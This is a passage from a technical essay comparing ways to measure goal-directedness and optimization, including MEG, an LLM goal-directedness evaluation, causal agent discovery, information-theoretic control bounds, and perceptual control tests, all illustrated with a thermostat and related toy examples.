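| MEG | 2 bits | 0.21 bits | 0 bits |

All three measures rank the cases in the same order, but only because the starting temperature varies. If a cold morning is the only starting state, MEG is 2 bits for both the thermostat and the stuck heater.

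The paper's experiments used a small grid in which an agent walks past a cliff to a goal square while wind sometimes blows it off course. Making the agent act randomly more often lowered its MEG toward zero, as expected. A second experiment enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG for the stated goal fell, because doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to do it. When the algorithm searched for the goal that best explained the behavior, MEG stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the stated one.

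Because of that search, MEG depends heavily on which variables the goals are defined over. Given a rich enough set of candidate goals, any deterministic policy has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions. The stuck heater gets only 0.21 bits for pursuing 20 degrees, but it would get the full 2 bits for pursuing "heater at +1". The paper's remedy is to measure goals over other variables, such as the temperature, and to treat a low result as a lack of evidence rather than proof that the system has no goal.

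### Comparing a system with its own best effort

A controller can fail because it lacks the ability to do better or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with a second counterfactual policy, the best one available to a system with the same capabilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with those capabilities − random performance)

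Suppose random play builds towers averaging 15 centimeters, and the model builds towers averaging 18 but would average 20 if it fully used its abilities. Then GD = (18 − 15)/(20 − 15) = 0.6. A model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a careful builder would measure several times and average. To find out what each model was capable of, the researchers separately had it estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to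 be tallest. Other tasks involved splitting the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, carrying out such a plan despite random disturbances, and doing all of this without being given the heights.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most fell short of 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but it still fell short of full use of its abilities. All of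 these models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

Models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that GD captures something more general than skill at one puzzle. The GD ranking also differed from the ranking by performance. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so its GD was lower. The method assumes that models try harder on short subtasks than on long tasks. If a model also makes less effort on the subtask, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its GD. A model may also stop measuring because its developers trained it to be brief, in which case it is trading one goal against another.

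On the thermostat, the formula works as its designers intended, but it oddly gives both the working thermostat and the stuck heater GD = 1. The stuck heater scores 1 because always choosing +1 is the best it can do. In the self-correcting room, the formula divides zero by zero.

### Goals that no action can affect

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) start from cases like that last one in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then optimal, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from searching for cheese. They conclude that behavioral definitions, unless suitably qualified, imply that any agent is goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. Their other examples are a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

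MEG seems to avoid this problem, because it is 0 whenever actions cannot affect the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard grant this in a footnote but reply that 0 is also the highest value any behavior could get in such a case, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. The reply is weak, because a tie at zero means that the behavior provides no evidence for the goal. A policy that picks actions purely at random also gets 0, so the tie is no reason to attribute a goal to an object such as a stone.

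The example does expose a limit, however, because a mouse that would run to cheese if there were any gets the same 0 as a mouse that would ignore it. Likewise, a working thermostat and a stuck heater both get 0 in the self-correcting room, although they would behave very differently in an ordinary one. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that estimating capabilities separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, could help with the stone and the black hole. But GD has a denominator of zero if the best policy does no better than chance. An experimenter has to put cheese in the grid to tell the two mice apart.

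### Policies that respond to the world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is centered on changing the environment to see how a system adapts. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the flow completely, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

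Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse on the middle of three squares, where ice makes it slide the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it switches to going left. Kenton and colleagues call changing the cheese's usual location a pre-policy intervention, because the mouse can take it into account when settling on a policy. They call secretly moving the cheese on a single trial a post-policy intervention, because the mouse has already settled on its policy and goes right as usual.

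In their causal model, the mouse's policy is a variable with its own causes, including how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be. To find agents, an experimenter changes how one part of the system works and looks for another part whose rule changes in response. She then disconnects the second part's output from everything downstream and repeats the change. If the second part's rule no longer changes, it changed the first time because of what that part's actions could achieve.

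Setting a policy by hand destroys this evidence. Intervening on a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, so installing a random policy breaks the link between how the heater works and the policy that controls it. Suppose one thermostat got its table of settings from a designer who studied the room, and another got the same table from a wiring accident. They act identically, so they get the same score against all four baselines and the same MEG. Telling them apart requires changing F, the physics that turns actions into outcomes, and letting the policy respond. Replacing the policy, scrambling a reading and redrawing the starting state all leave F unchanged.

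By this test, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools when it should warm, the thermostat will still output +1 in a cold room, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of a system trained by reinforcement learning, which usually stops adapting once training ends. Similarly, the bottle cap doesn't adjust to a wider bottle, but the factory would make wider caps.

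*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, objects that this approach requires someone to label some variables as mechanisms, meaning variables that set how other variables behave, but gives no rule for choosing them. The approach finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeler draws the mouse's policy as a separate mechanism variable, whereas MEG is the same either way. However, MEG reflects behavior only in the situations a system actually meets, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places. The paper suggests that computing MEG under interventions might fix this, but leaves that to future work.

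The analyst also chooses how much of the history to include, and that choice can reverse the result. With the thermostat's policy held fixed, rewiring the heater takes a cold room from −1 to −2. If the designers hear about the rewiring in time, they ship a thermostat with the opposite settings, and the room ends the morning at 20 degrees.

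## Corrupting what the controller senses

An engineer can interfere only with the wire that carries a thermostat's sensor reading, leaving its policy, its heater and the room as they are. If the room then misses its target temperature, the thermostat needed a correct reading to reach it. Some philosophers similarly ask whether a person would have acted differently given different reasons.

### Ways for a sensor to fail

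The engineer has to choose what the corrupted sensor does. It could get stuck on one reading, give each of the three readings with equal probability, or give shuffled readings, where each appears as often as usual but is unrelated to the room's temperature. It could also swap "cold" and "warm".

| Sensor fault | Success on a cold morning | Score on a cold morning | Success over all mornings | Final entropy over all mornings |
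|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck at "right" | 0 | infinite | 1/4 | 1.5 bits |
| Stuck at "cold" | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 | 1.5 bits |
| Uniform noise | 1/3 | 1.58 bits | 1/3 | 2.19 bits |
| Shuffled readings | 1/2 | 1 bit | 3/8 | 2.19 bits |
| "Cold" and "warm" swapped | 0 | infinite | 1/4 | 1.5 bits |

A sensor stuck at "right" makes the thermostat do nothing, so a cold room stays cold. A sensor stuck at "cold" makes the thermostat behave exactly like the heater jammed at +1. In both cases there is only one alternative reading, so the score can only be 0 or infinite.

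Uniform noise gives a finite score, but the score depends on how the manufacturer divides up the readings. If the sensor reports "warm" and "hot" separately and the thermostat treats them alike, the chance of a "cold" reading drops from 1/3 to 1/4 and the score rises to 2 bits. Shuffling avoids this problem because the frequencies of the two new readings add up to the old one's, but its score depends on the climate. Where nine mornings in ten are cold, a shuffled reading on a cold morning is correct 90% of the time, and the score falls to 0.15 bits.

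Corrupting a reading need not remove any information. With the swapped sensor, anyone who knew about the swap could still work out the temperature, so the reading and the room share the full 1.5 bits, but the thermostat's policy uses that information wrongly.

### How much a sensor can add

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limits the entropy a controller can remove to the best open-loop reduction, made without information about the state, plus the mutual information between the starting state and the action. We can see why by grouping the mornings by what the thermostat did. On the mornings when it chose +1, it acted just like a heater jammed at +1, so within that group it can't have removed more entropy than the best open-loop controller could. The same goes for the other settings. The thermostat's only advantage is that knowing which group a morning belongs to reduces the uncertainty about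 its starting temperature, on average by the mutual information.

In symbols, let H(x | a) be the average uncertainty about the starting state x that remains once we know the action a. Then

H(y) ≥ H(y | a) ≥ H(x | a) − best open-loop reduction

and subtracting both ends from H(x) gives the theorem.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate it with a controlled-NOT gate, which flips a bit if its control input is 1 and leaves it alone if the input is 0. Suppose the goal is to make an unknown bit predictable. Always flipping the bit doesn't help, because that only swaps its two possible values. Flipping it at random makes it less predictable, unless it was already equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if a sensor copies the bit to the control input, the gate leaves a 0 alone and flips a 1 to 0, so the final bit is always 0. The entropy removed equals the information the sensor gathered.

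The thermostat likewise meets the bound exactly: the 1.5 bits it removes equal 0 bits from open-loop control plus 1.5 bits of information.

A controller can also waste its information. Suppose the gate's sensor is wrong one time in ten. If the bit starts out 50–50, the gate still meets the bound, removing 0.53 bits of entropy with 0.53 bits of information. But if the bit starts as 0 nine times in ten, it also ends as 0 nine times in ten, so the gate removes no entropy even though it has gathered 0.21 bits of information.

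The "best open-loop reduction" has to be the best over all possible distributions of starting states, not just the actual one. Suppose any wrong setting trips a faulty heater, which leaves the room at one of 16 off-target temperatures at random. On the usual mix of mornings, the best blind choice is +1, which works half the time and leaves a final entropy of 3 bits. A thermostat with a good sensor always picks the right setting and ends with 0 bits, so it removes 3 bits more entropy than the best blind choice while using only 1.5 bits of information.

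The theorem still holds, because blind control would do no harm in a room that was certain to be cold. The best open-loop reduction over all starting distributions is therefore 0, even though it is −1.5 bits for the usual mornings.

### A blinded controller and the best blind controller

The theorem compares a controller with the best controller that has no sensor, rather than with itself after its sensor fails, and the two comparisons can give different answers.

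With shuffled readings, the thermostat keeps adjusting the temperature, often in the wrong direction. Over all mornings, the room ends on target with probability 3/8, one degree off in either direction with probability 3/16 each, and two degrees off with probability 1/8 each. The final entropy is therefore 2.19 bits, compared with 0 when the sensor works. This increase is larger than the 1.5 bits of information the working sensor supplied.

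The best blind heater would have ended with 1.5 bits, the figure used in the theorem. The thermostat causes the other 0.69 bits by acting on false readings.

Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, point out that a deterministic system without outside noise can conserve or destroy information but can't create it. The extra entropy therefore comes from the shuffled readings, which are a source of outside noise. They add 1.5 bits of randomness, and some of it ends up in the room's temperature. A stuck sensor adds none, so the thermostat does no worse on entropy than the best blind heater.

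Success rates show a similar gap. The best blind heater, always set to +1, succeeds on half of mornings, while the thermostat with shuffled readings succeeds on three-eighths. The best blind heater is the right comparison for someone deciding whether a sensor is worth its price, but someone worried that the sensor might fail tonight needs to know how the thermostat they already own would behave.

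Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, extends the comparison with the best blind (open-loop) controller from entropy to other costs. Under fairly weak assumptions, the mutual information between states and actions limits how far a controller can reduce the cost below that of the best blind controller. This limit never decreases as the information increases, and it is 0 when there is none. A controller that beats every blind controller must therefore be using some information about the state.

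The effect of an inaccurate sensor also depends on how strongly the policy responds to its readings. Touchette and Lloyd analyze a proportional controller whose sensor has random, normally distributed errors. If those errors are typically as large as the disturbances, the sensor still provides half a bit of information, and a controller that corrects by half the reading removes that much entropy. One that corrects by the full reading removes none, because it replaces each disturbance with a sensor error that is typically as large.

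Corrupting only part of a reading is even harder to interpret. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer picks a random string of five binary digits and a player guesses it. If the guess is right, the string changes to 00000; otherwise it stays the same. The player tries to minimize the entropy of the final string.

A player who sees none of the digits can get the entropy down to 4.94 bits. Seeing one digit lowers this only to 4.85, seeing four lowers it to 2.83, and seeing all five lowers it to 0. Hiding one digit therefore raises the lowest entropy the player can reach by 2.83 bits if she can see the other four, but by less than a tenth of a bit if she can't see any of them. An engineer who corrupts a sensor's channels one at a time may measure effects that don't add up to the effect of corrupting them all together.

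### Many time steps

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers one pass from sensing to acting, but a real thermostat takes readings repeatedly. Adding up the information from every step doesn't give an equally strong limit. Bania calls the many-step version in Touchette (2000), *Information-theoretic aspects in the control of dynamical systems*, "very weak". It establishes only that at least one strategy's gain over the best open-loop result is no more than the sum of the information gathered at each step. Other strategies may exceed that sum, because it ignores correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. The guarantee is nearly empty, since the best open-loop strategy satisfies it with zero gain and zero information.

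Adding up the steps can also count the same information twice. If the thermostat reads a cold room at 6:00 and again at 6:01, before the heater has done anything, the second reading adds no information. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, avoid this by counting at each step only what the new action reveals about the current state beyond what all the earlier actions revealed.

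Their formula tracks the uncertainty of an observer who knows what the controller has done. Touchette and Lloyd warn that reducing this kind of uncertainty isn't enough for control, since someone can learn the temperature of a room without changing it. But they give a similar step-by-step version of their own theorem, with every term conditional on the controller's past actions.

Some systems stay in place only if their controller keeps receiving new information. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller for the logistic map, a formula that turns each number x into r·x(1 − x) and behaves chaotically for many values of r. The controller made small changes to r to keep x near a point it would otherwise drift away from. Any choice of r made without measuring x spreads nearby values of x further apart, so the best open-loop reduction in entropy is negative.

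In one case, the theorem implies that the controller can't hold x within an interval narrower than about 1.5 times the precision of its sensor. Across about 10,000 simulated trajectories, a controller with a coarse but otherwise accurate sensor came close to its theoretical limit. One whose sensor had bell-curve errors fell well short of its own limit. When they switched the controller off after 100 steps, the instability returned immediately.

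### Stored and observed information

So far, the engineer has corrupted readings as they arrive. A system may also start out with information about its surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, treat these two kinds of information separately. They ask which information helps a physical system stay in existence, and they define the system's viability as minus the entropy of its state. The value of the information is the system's viability after some period, minus its viability after the same period if they had scrambled the information.

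To test stored information, they scramble the correlation present at the start. Each state of the system and each state of the environment remains as common as before, but the pairings are random. Everything then runs as usual. They give three examples:

- Rocks swapped between fields are about as likely to crumble over the next year as they were before, so their information has very little value.
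- Hurricanes moved to other places with warm ocean and cool air are about as viable an hour later, so the value is again low.
- Birds that have hidden food and remember where can't find it if they are moved to random surroundings. They are more likely to die within the year, so their information has a high value.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert test observed information by leaving the starting state unchanged and scrambling the information that later flows from the environment into the system. The system's next state can still depend on its current state, but no longer on the state of the environment. This removes transfer entropy, which measures how much knowing the environment's current state helps predict the system's next state when the system's own current state is already known. A bacterium that repeatedly senses the direction of food and swims toward it depends on this kind of information.

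A thermostat's readings are observed information, but a heater could instead be set every night using a perfectly accurate forecast. Cutting off information during the morning would not affect this heater, even though it responds to the weather just as well as the thermostat does. To find out what the heater depends on, an engineer would have to shuffle the settings among mornings before it starts.

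An ordinary thermostat probably resembles a rock by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, because a few wrong readings are unlikely to make it fall apart. We can apply their method to the room by replacing viability with success at reaching 20 degrees. But an outsider would then be choosing the goal, which they hoped to avoid by using survival.

The results also depend on which environments are in the shuffle. The hurricanes scored low because the shuffle only moved them to places where hurricanes can survive. If it had included deserts, many would have died out, and the hurricanes would have appeared to have valuable information about where they were. The period over which survival is measured matters too, since a bird that has just eaten can survive without its memory for a few minutes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the researcher chooses the period and the starting distribution,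 and suggest looking for the choices that maximize the measured information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble information partially, to find out how much of it matters. In one simulation, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which. This is 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the middle three places. Only 1.37 bits affect its survival, and scrambling the rest does the agent no harm.

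Scrambling all 2.32 bits of information lowered the agent's viability by 22.1 bits after five steps. The loss can exceed the amount of information scrambled because the agent still acts on it, as the thermostat did with shuffled readings, and walks to the wrong place. The loss is also large because the model represents death as a state with very high entropy that the agent almost never leaves.

Information can also have negative value. In a variation on the simulation, the agent moves away from the food, so scrambling its information helps it. Similarly, a thermostat wired backwards cools cold rooms and heats warm ones, so it succeeds only when the room starts at the right temperature, which happens on 1/4 of mornings. With shuffled readings, it succeeds on 5/16 of mornings. The improbability score can't reflect this harm because the score is 0 whenever the backward thermostat fails.

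### Good controllers without sensors

Corrupting the sensor gives no credit to a controller that doesn't need a sensor, such as the heater setting that brings any room to exactly 20 degrees. The comparison with the best blind policy also gives such a controller no credit.

Noise-cancelling headphones combine passive and active control. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* notes that their physical structure blocks some sound before the electronics do anything. Switching off the noise cancelling leaves this passive protection in place, so it isolates what the active part contributes. Feeding the microphone a recording of some other noise is a harsher test, because the headphones would then produce a sound wave that cancels nothing in the room, and the wearer might hear more noise than with the electronics off.

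### Readings the policy was not built for

A corrupted sensor can also produce readings that the controller would not normally receive. The thermostat's policy has entries for "cold", "right" and "warm", but none for "no signal". Suppose the manufacturer added a rule that turns the heater to +1 when the signal disappears, to keep the pipes from freezing. Cutting the wire on a cold morning would then bring the room to 20 degrees, and the thermostat would score 0. If the rule turned the heater off instead, the score would be infinite. In both cases the test measures the emergency rule and provides little information about how the thermostat uses its readings on an ordinary morning.

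Shuffled readings avoid this problem if the policy uses one reading at a time, but may not if it uses a history of readings. "Cold", "warm" and "cold" are all ordinary readings, but a room can't produce them in that order within three seconds, and a controller with safety checks might shut down. Replaying a complete recording from another morning keeps the order realistic. But the recording doesn't respond to the heater, so a controller that checks whether its actions have any effect could still detect the mismatch.

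Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test of observed information avoids part of this difficulty. At each step, it draws the system's next state from the responses the system would have, in its current state, to various environments. The system therefore never has to respond to an impossible signal, although the scrambling may still lead it into unusual states over time.

### Controlling the reading instead of the room

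Suppose a device uses a small heating element beside its thermometer to keep the reading at 20 degrees, while the rest of the room stays cold. If we rank outcomes by room temperature, the device fails and scores 0. If we rank them by the reading, it succeeds, but then corrupting the reading changes the outcome itself. A sensor stuck at 20 would count as a perfect success even with the device unplugged, so the device would again score 0.

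An ordinary thermostat also controls its thermometer's reading, and it controls the room's temperature only as long as the two match. If a lamp keeps the thermometer one degree warmer than the rest of the room, a thermostat set to 20 degrees will bring the reading to 20 and leave the room at 19.

An engineer can tell the devices apart without altering the signal by putting a shield between the thermometer and the heating element. The device that was warming its own thermometer can then no longer raise the reading. The ordinary thermostat works as before, because it can change the reading only by changing the temperature of the room.

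## Changing the state the world starts in

An engineer can also leave the thermostat and its wiring alone and change the room. She might prop a window open overnight so that the room starts a degree too cold instead of on target, then see whether it still reaches 20 degrees. The thermostat still runs as its manufacturer built it and gets true readings, so she doesn't have to invent a policy that nobody installed or send a reading that the room could not have produced.

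She still has to choose a set of starting states and a probability for each. She also has to decide which parts of the world she may disturb, because the thermostat is also part of that world.

### Basins and targets

*The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to end up in a small set of target states from any starting state in a larger basin of attraction, and that keeps heading for those targets if something disturbs it along the way.

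Flint illustrates this with a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate of x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. At each step it subtracts 0.001 times the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and it stops when the slope is almost zero. If someone pauses the program and overwrites the estimate with 5, the next steps bring it back down, and the answer is still 1.414. In most other software, overwriting a variable while the program is running usually has no effect, crashes the program or spoils the output.

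Flint takes the starting set to be every number the computer can represent, but the basin is smaller than that. Overwriting the estimate with −1 makes it converge to −1.414, which also minimizes the expression. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops and returns 0. At 30, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the estimates grow without limit. With the step size he gives, the positive numbers up to about 15.8 all lead to 1.414. That is still a large basin for a single target, so the example still works, but nobody could have inferred the basin's limits from the program's purpose.

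A ball in a valley has the same structure. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, even if someone nudges it on the way. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one while they are in motion changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. Flint also excludes the bottle cap. Its target set, with all the water inside the bottle, is no smaller than its basin, and a water molecule placed outside the bottle doesn't tend to go back in.

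One reviewer of the essay pointed out that the clause about disturbances is redundant. Moving the ball halfway through its roll is the same as starting it from the new position, so if that position is in the basin, the ball must still reach the bottom. A disturbance in the middle of a run is therefore a change of starting state. Its timing matters only if there is a deadline. If someone opens a window a second before the engineer reads the temperature, even a good thermostat can't correct the temperature in time.

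### Disturbing the ball or the robot

Flint next adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. The basin, measured in positions of the ball, stays the same. But if someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball alone would stop there, while a capable robot would lift it over. The system with the robot can withstand more kinds of disturbance, so Flint counts it as more robust and as optimizing to a greater degree.

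The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Flipping one bit in its memory might disable it, whereas few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. Another tiny change might reverse a sign in its code and make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target while leaving it just as good at reaching targets.

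In this example, the ball is the object of optimization and the robot is the engine. Someone who disturbs only the ball will find the system very robust, but would find it very brittle if they disturbed only the robot's memory. Similarly, the thermostat corrects a cold room, but if the engineer changes its stored target from 20 degrees to 25, it will bring the room to 25 just as reliably.

Disturbances can also help locate the engine. A reader of Flint's essay noted that turning up a thermostat's dial, or making its temperature sensor read low, makes the system settle at a higher temperature. Weakening the heater doesn't have this effect as long as the heater has power to spare. The system is therefore easier to retarget through the dial and the sensor than through the parts that carry out the thermostat's decisions.

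Brittleness is a less reliable guide. John Wentworth objected that a well-built AI system should be able to lose a server or a hard drive without losing its goal, so its engine would not be brittle. Flint agreed, and said that the sharp contrast between engine and object is a feature of current designs. A tree regrows after someone cuts it off at the trunk, and it has no division between engine and object.

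### Choosing the probabilities

Altair's *draft introduction to optimization* uses an imaginary planet to show how much depends on the probabilities. Space probes land all over the fog-covered planet, then roll toward one another and gather in clusters. This would be very surprising to someone who expected the probes to stay where they landed, but not to someone who knew that the planet was covered in craters and that the probes would roll downhill into them.

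A rocket that carries samples from the planet back to Earth raises the same difficulty. The analyst could treat every point in the space containing both planets as equally likely, or only the paths the rocket could follow with the fuel it has. Assuming more makes the rocket's arrival less surprising and lowers its score. Altair accepts that there is often no objective choice, and that the right distribution depends on what one wants to compare the outcome with.

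The choice of starting temperatures matters less for some devices than for others. The heater stuck at +1 succeeds on half of mornings in the usual climate, but on nine in ten in a climate where nine mornings in ten are cold. The working thermostat succeeds every time in both climates, because all the starting temperatures are in its basin.

Adding mornings when the room starts five degrees too cold would lower the thermostat's success rate. But the heater can add at most two degrees, so no policy could have succeeded on those mornings. An analyst grading the thermostat has to leave them out or count them separately as failures of the heater.

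### Subtracting the average run

Altair's formulas turn such a distribution into a score for one run. Let pₓ be the probability of a state at least as good as x. The relative optimization in going from state x to state y is the difference between their improbability scores:

Ω(y | x) = log₂(pₓ / p_y)

It is positive if the system moved up the preference ordering, negative if it moved down, and zero if it stayed at the same level. Some systems climb the ordering by default, which is why counterfactual optimization subtracts the average climb over a set X of starting states. If f(x) is the state that x turns into by the end of the run, then

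counterfactual optimization = Ω(f(x) | x) − average over x′ in X of Ω(f(x′) | x′)

With eight equally likely states ranked from worst to best, a state's p is the fraction of states at least as good as it, which is 1 for the worst state and 1/8 for the best. Going from the worst to the best is therefore worth log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Going from the fifth-worst, whose p is 1/2, to the best is worth 2 bits, and starting at the best and staying there is worth 0.

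A reliable controller reaches the best state from all eight starting states, while a fragile one reaches it only from the worst state and changes nothing when it starts in any other.

| Controller | Climb from the worst state | Average climb | Counterfactual optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 3 bits | 1.9 bits | 1.1 bits |
| Fragile | 3 bits | 0.4 bits | 2.6 bits |

As with the stuck heater earlier, failing on other runs raises the fragile controller's score. Every run of the reliable controller ends in the same state, so a run can beat the average only by starting in a worse state. The reliable controller's score of 1.1 bits measures how bad the starting state was, and on a run that starts at the best state and stays there, it scores −1.9 bits. Counterfactual optimization averages to zero over the whole set for any system, because the formula subtracts the average from each run.

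The same thing happens in the room. On a cold morning, the working thermostat and the stuck heater both climb 2 bits, from a miss to a success. The formula subtracts each device's average climb over all mornings, which is 1.5 bits for the thermostat and 0.5 for the stuck heater, so the thermostat scores 0.5 bits and the stuck heater 1.5. The averages alone rank the two devices correctly, but subtracting them reverses the order.

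Altair meant the average to represent what the system would do by default, but it can't if the controller is working in every run. If the set also includes rooms whose thermostats have other policies, with all 64 equally likely, the average climb is 0 and both devices score 2 bits, as they did when we replaced the policy.

### Cancelling a disturbance

The psychologist William Powers developed a test that gives credit for reliability. It belongs to perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to internal reference values. The experimenter guesses which quantity an organism is controlling, disturbs that quantity, and compares how far it moves with how far it would have moved had the organism not responded. If it moves much less than predicted, the organism is probably controlling it.

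*Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) describes a soldier standing at attention with his arms by his sides. Physics predicts that a sideways force of one kilogram will raise a relaxed arm about 30 degrees from the vertical. If the arm moves only 1 degree, the ratio of observed to predicted movement is 1/30, and the soldier is evidently holding his arm in place.

The basic model of a feedback loop in *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) gives this ratio a simple interpretation. The loop gain G is how strongly a signal affects itself by going once around the loop, from perception to action and back. Once the system has settled, a disturbance has 1/(1 + G) of the effect it would have had without feedback. For the soldier, this fraction is 1/30, so G is 29.

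If the disturbance has its predicted effect, the result is negative, because nothing opposed the disturbance. In a conventional experiment, the researcher hopes for the predicted effect. Powers and colleagues cite a study in which researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker near beavers. The beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker, which suggests that they build dams partly to silence running water. A reaction alone would not have been enough, since the test is whether the noise goes down.

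In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) used the test to find out which of four markers on a screen a person was controlling. Each marker drifted up and down under its own random disturbance. Moving a handle pushed two markers one way and the other two the opposite way. The subject chose one marker and held it still while the other three continued to drift.

For each marker, Powers calculated how much its position should vary if the handle's movements were unrelated to the disturbance. The variances of unrelated movements add, so if the handle and the disturbance each contributed a variance of 100, the marker's variance would be 200. If the handle opposed the disturbance perfectly, the marker's variance would be 0. In his experiments, the chosen marker varied far less than expected, while the others varied about as much as expected over ten-minute runs.

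A researcher using ordinary correlations to find the stimulus that drove the handle would probably have picked the wrong marker. The handle's position typically had a correlation above 0.99 with the invisible disturbance to the chosen marker, but below 0.1 with the position of the marker itself.

The test is better at identifying what a controller controls than how it works. When Powers changed how the handle moved the marker, subjects changed their hand movements to compensate, and the relationship between disturbance and response changed to match the new equipment. Very different controllers would produce nearly the same relationship if they all cancelled the disturbance.

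In a deterministic world, a different disturbance requires a different starting state, in this case that of the computer's random-number routine. But the predicted movement comes from changing the soldier's policy. His arm would move 30 degrees if his muscles did nothing, so the test compares his policy with inaction. It therefore gives him credit for holding his arm still every time, while Altair's formula would give him almost none.

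### Convergence without control

Many things converge without any controller. Readers of *The ground of optimization* suggested as examples a metal bar whose temperature evens out, a leaf that dries and turns yellow, and a galaxy that collapses into a large black hole. Flint accepted the black hole as an optimizing system and compared it to a ball rolling downhill. He rejected the leaf, arguing that most possible arrangements of its matter are decayed ones, so the target set is almost as large as the whole space.

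This answer may also rule out the ball. As another reader noted, a ball that comes to rest has turned its kinetic energy into heat, and there are vastly more ways to spread that energy among the molecules of the ball and the ground than to keep the ball moving. The ball's target set is therefore enormous too if we describe the system molecule by molecule. It is small if we describe only the ball's position, but so is the metal bar's if we describe only the temperature at each point. It seems that either both the ball and the bar qualify or neither does.

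Flint could reasonably include them both, since he is describing a spectrum on which passive systems rank low. Picking out controllers requires a further test, which Powers provides. After finding a quantity that resists disturbance, the experimenter has to check that the system senses it. A ball in a valley fails this test because it has no sensor. When Powers covered the chosen marker with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, while covering the other markers made no difference.

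The experimenter's prediction also has to include passive effects. In the self-correcting room, an engineer who forgot about the heat from the surrounding building would expect an open window to chill the room, find that it didn't, and wrongly credit the thermostat.

### How small is a small target?

Flint's definition requires a target set that is small compared with the basin, but doesn't specify how to measure either one. A reader asked whether a system would qualify if its target set included every possible state but one. Flint suggested in the comments that the degree of optimization could depend on the relative sizes of the target set and the basin, and be zero when they are the same size. The analyst would still have to decide how to count states.

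Another reader showed that the ratio is easy to inflate for any system by adding variables that have nothing to do with its task and having the system reset them all to zero at every step. The basin then includes every possible setting of those variables, while the target set is no larger than before. In the room, the manufacturer could have the thermostat switch off ten lamps each morning. If each lamp was equally likely to have been on or off, independently of the others, the entropy reduction would rise from 1.5 bits to 11.5 without any improvement in the heating.

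The reader suggested choosing the simplest description of the system, but doubted that everyone would agree on which was simplest. A preference ordering solves the problem more directly. If it ranks outcomes by temperature alone, the lamps don't affect the improbability score. But the analyst then has to say what the system is for, whereas Flint's definition was attractive partly because it let her discover the target by watching where the system went.

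### Solving a problem in one step

Wentworth's main objection was that the definition requires time to pass. He imagined a program that finds the minimum of a function by solving algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. The program seems to optimize, yet it has no estimate that gradually improves, and its input is a function, which is a different kind of thing from its answer. It doesn't move from a larger set of possible answers to a smaller one.

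Flint replied that programs like this usually contain a repeated procedure. For example, solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula requires a square root, which a computer may find by successive approximation. Wentworth answered that the repeated procedure solves only part of the problem, so its target differs from the whole program's. Another reader proposed treating the memory location that will hold the answer as the thing that converges, because it ends up with the right value whatever it held before. Wentworth pointed out that this is true of any deterministic program that produces an output, and the reader accepted that consequence.

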